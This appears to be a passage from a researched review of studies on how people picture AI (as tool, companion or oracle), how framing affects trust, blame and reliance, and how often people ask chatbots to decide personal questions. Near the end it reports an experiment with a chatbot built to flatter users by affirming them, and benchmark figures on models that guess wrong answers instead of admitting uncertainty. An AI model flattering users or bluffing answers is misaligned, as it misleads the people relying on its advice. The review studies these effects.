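The table shows one way to sort the metaphors into tool, companion, oracle and weapon framings, with shares of all 11,790 answers. Cheng and colleagues did not sort them into these framings.

| Framing | Metaphor groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tool, search engine, computer, library, synthesizer | 35% |
| Between tool and companion | Assistant | 8% |
| Companion | Friend | 2% |
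| Oracle | Genie (including fortune tellers), teacher, god | 8% |
| Weapon | None | 0% |
| None of the four | Brain, robot, future shaper, mirror, child, lifeform, animal, unexplored realm, folklore, thief | 36% |
| In no group | | 10% |

The tool framing is well ahead when search engines and libraries count as tools. But people also consult both for answers, and if they count as oracles instead, the oracle framing reaches 22% and the tool framing falls to 21%. The companion framing is rare however the metaphors are sorted, and would reach only 4% even if it included pets and other animals.

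None of the 20 groups of metaphors is about weapons. The closest answers compare AI to a hammer that can build or destroy, which the researchers filed under "tool", and to nuclear proliferation, which they filed under "god". This doesn't show that few Americans see AI as a weapon, because the researchers asked how AI works. Someone who expects armies to use AI as a weapon might still not compare it to a missile, which is a poor description of how a chatbot works. A question about what AI is for might have produced quite different answers.

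More than a third of the answers fit none of the four framings. Many, such as "brain" and "robot", describe what AI resembles but not what it is for. "Child" and "thief", by contrast, suggest different views of responsibility. A child makes mistakes because it is still learning, so the blame would fall on whoever raised it, and the remedy would be better teaching and supervision. If AI is a thief, its victims are the writers, artists and workers whose material or jobs it takes. People who see AI this way might want payment for creators or stronger copyright more than accuracy checks or warnings.

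### After August 2024

No published survey seems to have asked a national sample the same question since. The Making Science Public blog post *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) compares a list of metaphors from August 2024 with one from 2025 and finds a move from wonder to criticism, with crystal balls and oracles giving way to funhouse mirrors and snake oil. But the first list came from public discussion and the second from academic literature, so the change may only show that scholars are more critical than marketers. Both lists were made with the help of the chatbot Claude. Unlike the survey, they include comparisons close to the weapon framing, such as a nuclear bomb and a doomsday machine.

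In a newer study, *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* (2026), teenagers compared AI to a brain, a psychologist and a friend who is always there. These comparisons resemble the warm, human-like metaphors that were becoming more common in the American survey, but a study of school students can't show whether that trend continued among adults.

The warmth Americans expressed in 2023 and 2024 is also a poor guide to how they feel about AI now. Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and only 9% were more excited than concerned. These findings need not conflict with the warmer metaphors, because a person can compare a chatbot to a helpful assistant and still worry about what AI will do to jobs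 or elections.

### How people explain chatbots, and where they go wrong

A one-sentence metaphor leaves out most of a folk theory. Li, Kim and Lou (*Into the black box*, 2026) used focus groups to hear laypeople explain chatbots at greater length. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what characteristics it has and what users can expect of it. People formed these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out and comparing them to familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used the chatbots.

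Facebook's users rarely had a way to check their theories. Researchers know more about how chatbots work, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains what people commonly get wrong about the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lin argues that each misconception treats something true as if it explained the whole system.

| Misconception | What is true | What is wrong |
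|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Models first learn by predicting the next piece of text | Companies then train them further and connect them to tools, which changes what they can do |
| It is the average of the internet | Models learn patterns from huge amounts of text | They learn a wide range of possible answers, and bland ones mostly reflect product settings |
| It just memorises its training data | Models sometimes repeat passages word for word | Most answers recombine patterns from many sources |
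| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Chatting does not change the model itself | The product around the model may store chats and use them later |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some filters are separate and removable | Safety training changes the model itself, which was never neutral |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Fluency does not prove a mind, and the lack of a human-like mind does not make the skill unreal |

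The mistake about memory can affect what people disclose. The woman with the headache expected the chatbot to have forgotten her blood pressure tablets by the next day, but she would be wrong if the product saved her chats. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) found four mental models in 21 interviews, and it also links people's understanding of these products to their privacy decisions.

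Lin argues that experts and institutions hold folk theories too, and found traces of them in academic publishers' rules on AI. The American Psychological Association, for example, warns that the organisation running a generative AI system will likely have access to whatever people enter. Lin objects that products differ in what they store, who can see it and whether companies reuse it for training. The warning is sensible for someone using a consumer chatbot, but a rule that distinguished between products could allow the safer ones.

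On regulation, Lin argues that people who see AI as just a parrot will underestimate its risks, and that people who see it as a person will turn too early to questions such as AI rights. Lin gives no new data on how many people hold each misconception or which policies they support. In one legal case, a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that a chatbot was responsible for its own words, as a person would be, and held Air Canada liable for wrong information the chatbot gave a customer on the airline's website.

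### What people mean by "AI slop"

Some people now encounter AI mainly through the many odd pictures and videos in their feeds, which they call "AI slop". "Slop" does not appear among the 20 metaphor groups. Cambridge Dictionary added this meaning of the word in June 2025, ten months after the metaphor survey ended.

In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 posts and comments containing the term "slop" from six Reddit forums, written between January 2023 and October 2025. They coded 305 as describing defects in the content, such as merged bodies, cruelty to animals, nonsensical plots and false information. In 35 cases the defect was simply that a machine had made the content. Complaints about platforms that kept pushing slop into people's feeds appeared in 110, and 103 blamed someone, warned of harm to society or described ways of fighting back. A post or comment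 could fall into more than one category.

In 68 posts or comments, people said they enjoyed AI-made content, often as a guilty pleasure, and some insisted that what they liked was not slop. Li and Banks therefore define slop partly by its defects, the platforms that spread it, and the fact that audiences argue over it. None of the four framings captures this idea well. People who complain about slop see AI as closer to a source of pollution than to an instrument or an adviser.

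The sample can't show how common these views are, because it contains only people who used an insulting term, partly in forums devoted to mocking such content. It is more useful for seeing whom they blamed. Those who assigned responsibility named creators, advertisers, platforms and technology executives. Like the Facebook and Twitter users before them, they mostly made their demands of companies. They reported videos, signed petitions and asked for their recommendations to be reset. Some clicked "not interested" hundreds of times and still saw slop in their feeds, and one was thinking of going back to cable television.

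## AI presented as a tool, a machine or a companion: two experiments on trust

The metaphor survey could not show whether calling AI a friend makes people trust it or the reverse. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered, randomised experiments that tested the effect of such descriptions using short videos about large language models. The first, in November 2024, measured the beliefs and trust of 470 Americans. The second, in August 2025, measured how another 604 used a chatbot's answers.

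### Three videos and Dennett's stances

The videos draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three "stances" people can take to explain and predict what a complicated thing does. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer explains its next move by the currents in its circuits. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the computer will do what its makers built it to do, and expects a legal and sensible move without knowing about circuits. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will move its queen because it "wants" to protect it. The intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what a strong chess program will do, and taking it does not require believing that the computer has feelings.

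Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator and much the same passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text. The rest differed:

- **Machine (physical stance).** The narrator explained that a model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. After "My favorite summer activity is going to the", for example, it might choose "beach" or "mountains". Strictly speaking this describes a procedure and not physics, but it is an account of a mechanism.
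- **Tool (design stance).** The narrator listed uses such as summarising text and gave tips, for instance to ask for the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of just asking about Paris.
- **Companion (intentional stance).** The narrator compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and called models "social and intelligent beings". The model appeared as a robot, whereas in the other two videos it was a box.

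Chen and colleagues chose people who had no background in computer science and said they knew little about AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch one of the videos or no video, with a little under 120 people in each group.

### Effects on beliefs and stated trust

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The researchers grouped items that people tended to rate alike.

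| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Thinking, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Feeling and selfhood, such as having free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily states | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like models are overall | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the ratings for thinking and feeling by about half a point each. Participants evidently drew their own conclusions from it, because the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. But few viewers probably came to believe that chatbots have emotions, since an average of 2.15 is still close to "not at all".

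The machine and tool videos did not change these ratings. Perhaps most people already thought language models did not have much of a mind, so they learned nothing new from hearing the models described as tools or machines. But watching any of the videos made participants more confident in their ratings.

Participants trusted LLMs more after the tool video than after the companion video, though one might expect people to trust a friend more. They rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the results from LLMs" at 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video. The machine group and the group without a video fell in between, and only the difference between tool and companion was reliable. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives an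 effect size (*d*) of about 0.4, between small and medium.

The framing may not be the only reason for this difference. The tool video also taught people how to get better answers, and its viewers were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39, compared with 4.70 without a video). Its narrator ended by stressing the importance of knowing how to use models "to obtain reliable information". The companion video's narrator ended on the importance of knowing "when we can trust them", so only that video closed with a hint of doubt about trusting the models. A cleaner test would give both groups the same tips and the same last sentence.

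The machine video explained that a chatbot only predicts words. People who watched it felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing, at 4.98 compared with 4.48.

### Diving at Port Royal

In the second experiment, new participants watched the same videos or none, then answered eight two-choice questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta. The language model GPT-4o had written Theta's replies in advance. Each reply was either right or wrong, and either consistent or self-contradictory. Every participant saw two replies for each of the four combinations.

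One question was whether people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a Jamaican port city that slid into the sea in an earthquake in 1692. The correct answer is yes. The table summarises Theta's four possible replies.

| | Consistent | Self-contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Yes. Guided tours and organised dives visit parts of the city. | Yes. Licensed companies take divers there, and the government has completely banned diving in the area. |
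| **Wrong** | No. The water is too deep for recreational divers. | No. Ash and coral bury the whole site, and it is a popular diving spot open all year. |

Someone who has never heard of Port Royal can still notice that a place cannot both ban divers and welcome them. This contradiction is a reason to doubt the reply, though it doesn't show whether "yes" or "no" is right. The consistent replies contain no such clue. Depth could plausibly prevent people from diving somewhere, but it doesn't at Port Royal.

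Chen and colleagues measured reliance as the share of questions on which a participant's answer matched Theta's. They did not ask for an answer beforehand, so this share includes questions on which participants would have given the same answer without Theta.

Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time. The videos did not significantly change this overall rate, which ranged from 74% after the tool video to 77% after the companion video. Contradictions had a much larger effect, as participants followed 85% of the consistent replies but only 62% of the self-contradictory ones.

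The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who watched it followed 57% of the self-contradictory replies, compared with roughly 64% in the other three groups. They had heard how a model produces text, so they may have read the replies more critically, or they may have been quicker to treat a contradiction as a sign of a faulty machine.

Doubting the replies more did not necessarily lead to better answers, because half of the self-contradictory replies were right. Someone who follows 57% of both the right and the wrong replies gets half the questions right, as does someone who follows 64% of both. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the machine group rejected wrong replies more often than right ones.

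No video appeared to help people reject replies that were wrong but consistent. The machine group followed 87% of consistent replies, about the same as the other groups. The researchers did not test whether the videos worked differently on right and wrong replies, because they had chosen questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. Across all groups, people followed about 80% of the wrong replies and 71% of the right ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

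Participants answered about 45% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin. This was partly because the questions had counterintuitive answers. For example, more people have been to the bottom of the Mariana Trench, the deepest part of the ocean, than to the surface of the moon. Most people would guess the opposite, so a wrong reply from Theta would match their guess. Theta was also wrong half the time, far more often than a good chatbot would be on such questions.

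For the woman with the headache, a consistent but wrong answer is more dangerous than one that contradicts itself. Knowing that a chatbot predicts words might lead her to double-check contradictory advice, but it would not help her spot a wrong dose in an otherwise sensible paragraph.

The companion video again affected people's beliefs in this second experiment, nine months after the first, but using Theta seemed to weaken the effect. Companion-video viewers who rated the minds of language models before answering the questions gave an average of 5.83 for thinking, compared with 5.41 among those who rated them afterwards. The tool group showed a similar drop. Many of Theta's replies were visibly muddled, so a chatbot that worked well might not have lowered the ratings.

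### Seeing a mind in AI and relying on it

Chen and colleagues' companion video made people see more of a mind in language models but did not make them trust or follow the models more. Researchers often worry that people who see a mind in AI will trust it too much. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, includes a warning that attributing mental states to AI might lead people to rely too much on its advice and emotional support.

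One explanation is that "mind" covers several things that affect trust differently. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separated intelligence from the capacity to feel. They asked 410 Americans 40 questions about population, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After answering, participants saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT, and they could then change their answers. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time, which left their scores almost unchanged.

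Participants also rated ChatGPT's mental capacities from 1 to 100, giving it an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for feelings and other experiences. Those who rated its intelligence higher took more of its advice. Among participants who rated its intelligence equally, those who credited it with more feelings took slightly less. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased.

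The results on consciousness show why trust and reliance need separate measures. People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious reported more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. But they did not follow its advice more often; if anything, they followed it slightly less (−0.10). A questionnaire alone would have suggested that belief in conscious AI makes people rely on it. Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice on this particular quiz, however, did correlate with taking that advice (0.58).

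Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. Participants who rated the thinking of language models one point higher had about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta, enough to raise a typical agreement rate from 75% to about 78%. Ratings of the models' feelings had no clear link with agreement. Both studies found correlations between people's beliefs and their behaviour, so finding a chatbot's answers convincing may lead people to conclude that it is intelligent, rather than the reverse.

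Quizzes about population and scuba diving are also a poor test of whether feelings affect trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. People trusted a model more when they found it warmer, more understanding or more competent. Warmth and understanding made more difference on personal topics, such as relationship advice, than on factual ones.

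These results fit the metaphor survey, in which warmth predicted trust much better than human-likeness did. A patient, encouraging chatbot can seem warm without seeming to feel anything. Someone who asks it about a divorce may also care more about being understood than someone who asks about Port Royal. The companion video described models as understanding and caring, but participants only read factual replies from Theta and never had a conversation in which they could have felt understood.

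### Credit and blame for AI art

The words people use for AI may also affect whom they hold responsible. In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with an algorithm, for $432,500. Christie's said the picture was "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the picture, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist whose published code Obvious had apparently adapted.

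*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether describing AI as a tool or as an agent changes who people hold responsible for its output. Of about 320 participants, half read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and half read about an AI artist that created the work. The art either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine. When the story presented the AI as an agent, participants assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the algorithm, and less to the human artist. They divided the $400,000 award or fine among the humans in much the same way.

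Compared with the agent wording, the tool wording moved both credit and blame from the developer to the user. But the experiment had no neutral description, so it can't show which wording changed people's minds. Participants held the artist more responsible than any other human under both wordings.

### Whether tool language protects developers

A newer experiment suggests that people blame a company less when its AI is described as an agent, whereas the previous result, if it applied generally, would mean that companies could reduce their share of the blame by calling their products tools. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 American students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put several patients in hospital and killed one. One version said that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it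 recommended a dangerous home cure". The other described Dr. A.I. as a product that a company had designed, and avoided presenting the chatbot as the one who acted. Petersen and Almor report that students held the company less responsible when the wording presented the AI as an agent. The wording did not change how responsible they held the patients who followed the advice.

This result is fragile. Students' average rating of the company's responsibility was actually slightly higher with the agent wording, at 72 out of 100 compared with 69. The reported effect appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for students' experience with AI. Their average rating of the AI's responsibility was about 50 under both wordings, although the wording seemed to have some effect on students with little experience of AI.

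The stories may also explain part of the disagreement. In the art experiment, an artist used the tool to make something. In the story about Dr. A.I., the wording that avoided treating the AI as an agent drew attention to the company that built it, and the patients were victims more than users. Calling AI a tool may therefore shift responsibility to whichever human the story presents as in charge, though neither experiment tested this directly.

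In some of Carro and Lagnado's stories about hacked bank accounts, the developer had either ignored safety test results or never run the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally causal and blameworthy whether the AI followed a user's order to hack or chose to hack by itself, although the blame they gave the user and the AI did change. If people already expect developers to test their products, using a different word for the product might do little to excuse the developers.

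The evidence is too limited to say that calling AI a tool generally shifts blame from developers to users. It had that effect in a story about art, but there is no good evidence that it does when a chatbot harms someone. A company that calls its chatbot a tool in court might even remind the jury that somebody made it.

Thinking of AI as a tool does not stop people from blaming it, either. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that could warn of danger. They rated how responsible the driver and the AI were on a scale from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, the AI's rating was 47 points higher and the driver's 28 points lower if the assistant had been on rather than off. Yet most participants called the assistant a tool. In a follow-up with 194 people, participants did not assign such a share of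 responsibility to a warning system without AI. When the driver avoided a crash with the assistant on, participants gave the AI about as much credit as the driver.

### AI as a teammate or an employee

Many companies now describe AI as a colleague. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers said it was useful to treat a language model as a teammate when brainstorming, but they worried about who would answer for its errors. One researcher said that once AI starts to feel like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

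People tend to hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI than when it is another person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in all. The researchers described a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without saying which member was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that human. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less freedom to act on its own, and found that views about AI's mind did not explain it. They did not preregister the studies.

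Carro and Lagnado found a similar readiness to blame humans when they reversed the roles in the hacking story. When an AI ordered a person to hack accounts, participants rated the person's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 57. The person's blame was also 87 when the person gave the order. Participants apparently excused a person for following orders less readily than they excused an AI.

At work, however, calling AI an employee can make people check its work less. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from the consulting firm BCG ran a randomised experiment with managers in human resources and finance. The managers reviewed documents containing errors, which they believed came from an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports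 that managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts checked 16% less when they thought the author was an AI team member named Alex-3 than when they thought it was an unnamed AI tool. The label made little difference among other managers.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an employee. Under that label, individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points and the AI's rose by 8. The drop in errors found is better evidence about over-reliance than a trust rating, because the managers had errors in front of them and missed more of them. The videos about language models may have had so little effect on reliance because five minutes of video is less likely to change what people do than a label that matches how their company already works.

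The bank studies and the experiment with managers make different comparisons, so their results are compatible. People may hold a human more responsible alongside an AI than alongside another human, but less responsible when the AI is described as having a job title than when it is described as software. One manager told the researchers that the company had named an AI agent Kevin, and that when something went wrong, people there asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

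## AI as an oracle: what people ask it to decide for them

The managers who missed errors under the "AI employee" label had documents they could check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner has nothing comparable to check, and may still act on the answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how people bring such questions to language models. Its first author, Myra Cheng, also led the earlier metaphor survey. In the paper, using a model as an oracle means asking it for a judgment or a decision on a subjective personal question. The term describes only the request, which people can make without seeing the model as an all-knowing authority.

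The researchers compare chatbots with older decision aids, such as the Oracle of Delphi, tarot cards and coin tosses. These could help by making people put their problem into words and then interpret a vague answer. Someone who feels disappointed when a coin lands on heads has learned what they wanted. A chatbot gives a specific, confident answer at any hour and often agrees with the person asking, which may leave that person less to work out. The researchers offer this as a reason to study the subject and did not test it.

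### Four kinds of personal question

Cheng and colleagues divide personal questions into those about a person's beliefs and those about their actions. They then separate oracle requests, in which the user asks the model to supply the judgment, decision or wording, from requests for help that leave these to the user. The examples below are theirs.

| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
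| Beliefs: understanding oneself or others | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
| Beliefs: judging right and wrong | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Actions: choosing what to do | "What should my fitness goals be?" | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
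| Actions: expressing oneself to others | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

The typology leaves out factual questions, fiction, translation and business writing. It also leaves out messages in which people only describe how they feel, because the researchers could not tell from the text whether the writer wanted advice.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the messages. Two people independently labelled 219 of them. One person's labels matched the model's on 72% of these messages and the other's on 74%, while about 11% would match by chance. The model did worst on requests to interpret a situation. Of 30 messages it put in that category, one person put nine there and the other put 14. Many of the rest were requests for a moral judgment, which also count as oracle requests, so the totals for oracle requests are more reliable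 than the split between types.

The labels also depend only on wording. A person who types "Was my manager unfair?" may want a verdict, or may just want to talk it through, as they would with a friend.

### How often people ask for a verdict

The researchers first analysed prompts from two public collections. They used 60,376 WildChat prompts that touched on something personal, sent to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024, and 8,526 ThoughtTrace prompts from 1,058 people, collected in 2026. Even so, only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts were personal questions of the kinds in the table.

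In both WildChat and ThoughtTrace, more than 90% of requests about beliefs were oracle requests. Few people asked for several ways to read a text message or several views of a quarrel. Requests about actions were more evenly split. When people were choosing what to do, 44% of requests in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace asked the model to choose. When they wanted to write to someone, 56% of requests in WildChat and 52% in ThoughtTrace asked it to write the message from scratch.

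In ThoughtTrace, men made oracle requests at a higher rate than women, and people aged 34 and under at a higher rate than older people. People who used AI at least weekly also made more oracle requests than those who used it less often. Education made no clear difference.

The share of oracle requests in WildChat did not change significantly over the 14 months it covers. Among personal questions, the share of requests for interpretations and moral judgments grew, while the share of requests for a range of options shrank. But WildChat contains many heavy users, and the people using it may have changed over that period.

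Cheng and colleagues built a website where users could upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories, which let the researchers follow the same people over time. They looked for Americans who had had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot and used one for personal matters. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. Together they donated 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, including 30,645 personal questions.

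Among these personal questions, the odds that a given person's message was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 40% increase in the odds would raise a 50% share to about 58%. The researchers compared each person with their own earlier messages, so new kinds of users joining later can't explain the rise.

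However, oracle requests stayed at about the same share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the model to write personal messages for them. When writing is excluded, the odds of an oracle request among all messages rose by 30% a year. The total number of messages also roughly doubled each year, so the number of oracle requests grew quickly either way.

The models improved over the same four years, so the data can't show how much of the change came from users and how much from better answers. When the researchers asked donors why they took personal questions to AI, 81% said it was available when they needed it, 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgmental.

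### What people think they ask for

Before donating their data, participants said which of the eight kinds of request they had made in the past six months and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind they made most often.

People mostly erred by underestimating how often they made oracle requests. When a kind of oracle request was among the three a person made most often, that person had ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle requests. Across the whole group, asking AI to decide what to do was the most common kind of request but came third in people's rankings. Asking it to lay out considerations came second in their rankings but was the second least common kind.

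The questionnaire's wording may explain some of this gap. It described laying out considerations as "Help me get more information to make a judgment", which could include looking up train times before deciding on a trip. The software would have counted that as a factual question and left it out. A person whose ranking was reasonable given the wording could therefore appear to have misjudged their own behaviour. The problem is smaller for asking AI to decide, which the survey described plainly as "Decide what I should do."

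After the upload, the website showed participants charts of their use with examples from their conversations. Nearly all of them accepted the charts as accurate, and 35 of the 52 expressed surprise. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Another asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

Twenty-five participants said they used AI about the right amount, 23 said they used it more than they wanted and four said less. When the researchers asked participants for one change they would make, 19 said they would make fewer oracle requests and seven wanted to use AI for more things.

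The charts labelled oracle requests "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself". The researchers tried not to suggest that either was bad, and never listed harms of AI use. But few people like being told that they let a machine tell them what to think, so these labels may have caused some of the discomfort.

### Warm metaphors and flattering chatbots

Cheng and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 520 Americans to see whether people ask AI for verdicts more than they ask other people. Participants chose a dilemma from a list, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact a lost friend, and discussed it online. The researchers told about half of them that their partner was an AI and told the rest that it was another participant. Everyone actually talked to a language model, which played a human in the second group.

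Of the people who believed they were talking to an AI, 65% made at least one oracle request, meaning they asked for a verdict, compared with 51% of those who were told their partner was a human stranger. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages in the AI group and 11% in the other group.

The label may not fully explain the gap, because a model that plays a human also writes differently. The gap had already appeared in participants' second message (17% compared with 8%), when they had seen only one reply from their partner. The model's behaviour therefore had less chance to cause it, but even one reply can affect what a person asks next.

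Participants also rated which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. The AI label was associated with more requests for a verdict, but participants with an AI partner changed their leaning no more than those with a supposed human, and rated their partner about equally trustworthy. With both groups combined, people who made an oracle request changed their leaning more than people who didn't. They may have followed the answers, or they may have been less decided from the start, which would have made them both more likely to ask and easier to sway.

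Before the conversation, the AI group had given metaphors for AI, as in the metaphor survey, and a language model rated how warm each one was. People whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of making at least one oracle request. In a group where 65% of people make such a request, that would mean an increase to about 75%.

This result suggests that seeing AI as a friend may also influence how often people ask it for verdicts, although one might have expected the most requests from people who see it as a god or a genie. It fits the earlier finding that warmth affects trust more on personal topics than on factual ones. The link between warmth and requests is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't change anyone's metaphor. None of the individual differences they had preregistered as possible predictors was related to oracle requests, so the result for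 warmth needs a second study.

A chatbot's behaviour can also affect what people ask of it. Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,405 messages from an earlier experiment, in which 1,015 Americans talked regularly for three weeks to one of three chatbots. One flattered users by affirming what they said, one challenged them, and a balanced one did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 4.4% of those to the balanced one. Because the experiment assigned chatbots at random, this is better evidence of causation than the link with warm metaphors.

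But people made just as many oracle requests to the chatbot that challenged them (5.5%) as to the one that flattered them, so flattery can't be the only cause. Both chatbots gave more direct judgments and decisions than the balanced one. A chatbot that keeps giving its opinion, whether or not it agrees with the user, may encourage people to ask for more. Oracle requests increased over the three weeks among users of the flattering chatbot, but a direct comparison of the three groups showed no difference in trend, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery makes people more and more dependent.

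### Why it is hard to know when to rely on the answers

People who ask an AI for a decision may not follow its answer. Someone who asks "Should I quit my job?" may disagree and stay. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether people followed the advice in the donated conversations they studied, or whether it harmed them. They cite earlier research in which people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to apologise, so harm is possible, but nobody can tell from the number of requests how often it occurs.

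Even with records of what people did next, researchers could not calculate over-reliance in the usual way, because personal questions have no established correct answers. Whether someone should leave a partner depends on their values and on things that neither they nor the chatbot know yet. If they leave and are unhappy, they might have been unhappier had they stayed. For the same reason, users rarely get the clear feedback that would teach them when to trust the advice.

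Cheng and colleagues suggest that someone who finds AI useful for facts may come to expect the same certainty about a relationship. They didn't test this idea, but it would explain why people ask a chatbot whether their manager was fair even though they know it has never met the manager.

Many personal questions also contain factual ones. Whether to quit a job depends partly on notice periods and savings, and the woman with the headache who asks whether she can wait until Monday needs to know which symptoms are urgent. These factual questions do have right answers, but models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, covers facts in fields such as health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were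 not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at certain settings.

At the other end, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026. Yet Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which shows that a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often when it doesn't have the answer.

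Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 hard questions correctly. On the remaining 30, one gives a wrong guess 59% of the time and the other 4% of the time. Otherwise, they respond that they don't know.

| | Guesses 59% of the time | Guesses 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | about 18 | about 1 |
| Admits it does not know | about 12 | about 29 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | about 20% | under 2% |

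Users of the first model should check anything important, while users of the second can accept most of what it states as fact. People who trust both equally will rely too much on the first or too little on the second. Everyday questions are easier than those in the test, so both models should give a smaller share of wrong answers in ordinary use. Even a model that always admitted when it didn't know a fact could still be overconfident when advising someone on whether to divorce.

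### Safeguards for reliance that people do not notice

The oracle framing suggests safeguards such as accuracy checks and a right of appeal, which suit cases where an institution lets AI decide. Someone whose bank uses AI to refuse a loan knows about the refusal and can challenge it. A person who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job has handed over the decision voluntarily, perhaps without noticing, and has nobody to appeal to. Accuracy checks would help with the facts in the chatbot's answer but not with its recommendation about whether to take the job.

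Showing people their own use seems an obvious remedy if the problem is that they don't notice it. The donated histories give this some support, since most participants were surprised and more than a third planned to make fewer oracle requests. But Cheng and colleagues measured these plans immediately after showing the charts and did not check whether anyone kept to them, whereas the researchers who showed Facebook users their hidden posts wrote to them again months later. The people who completed Cheng and colleagues' study had also agreed to let Google's software sort years of their private conversations, which many others would refuse. A chatbot company already holds its users' conversations and could show them a similar summary without a new upload.

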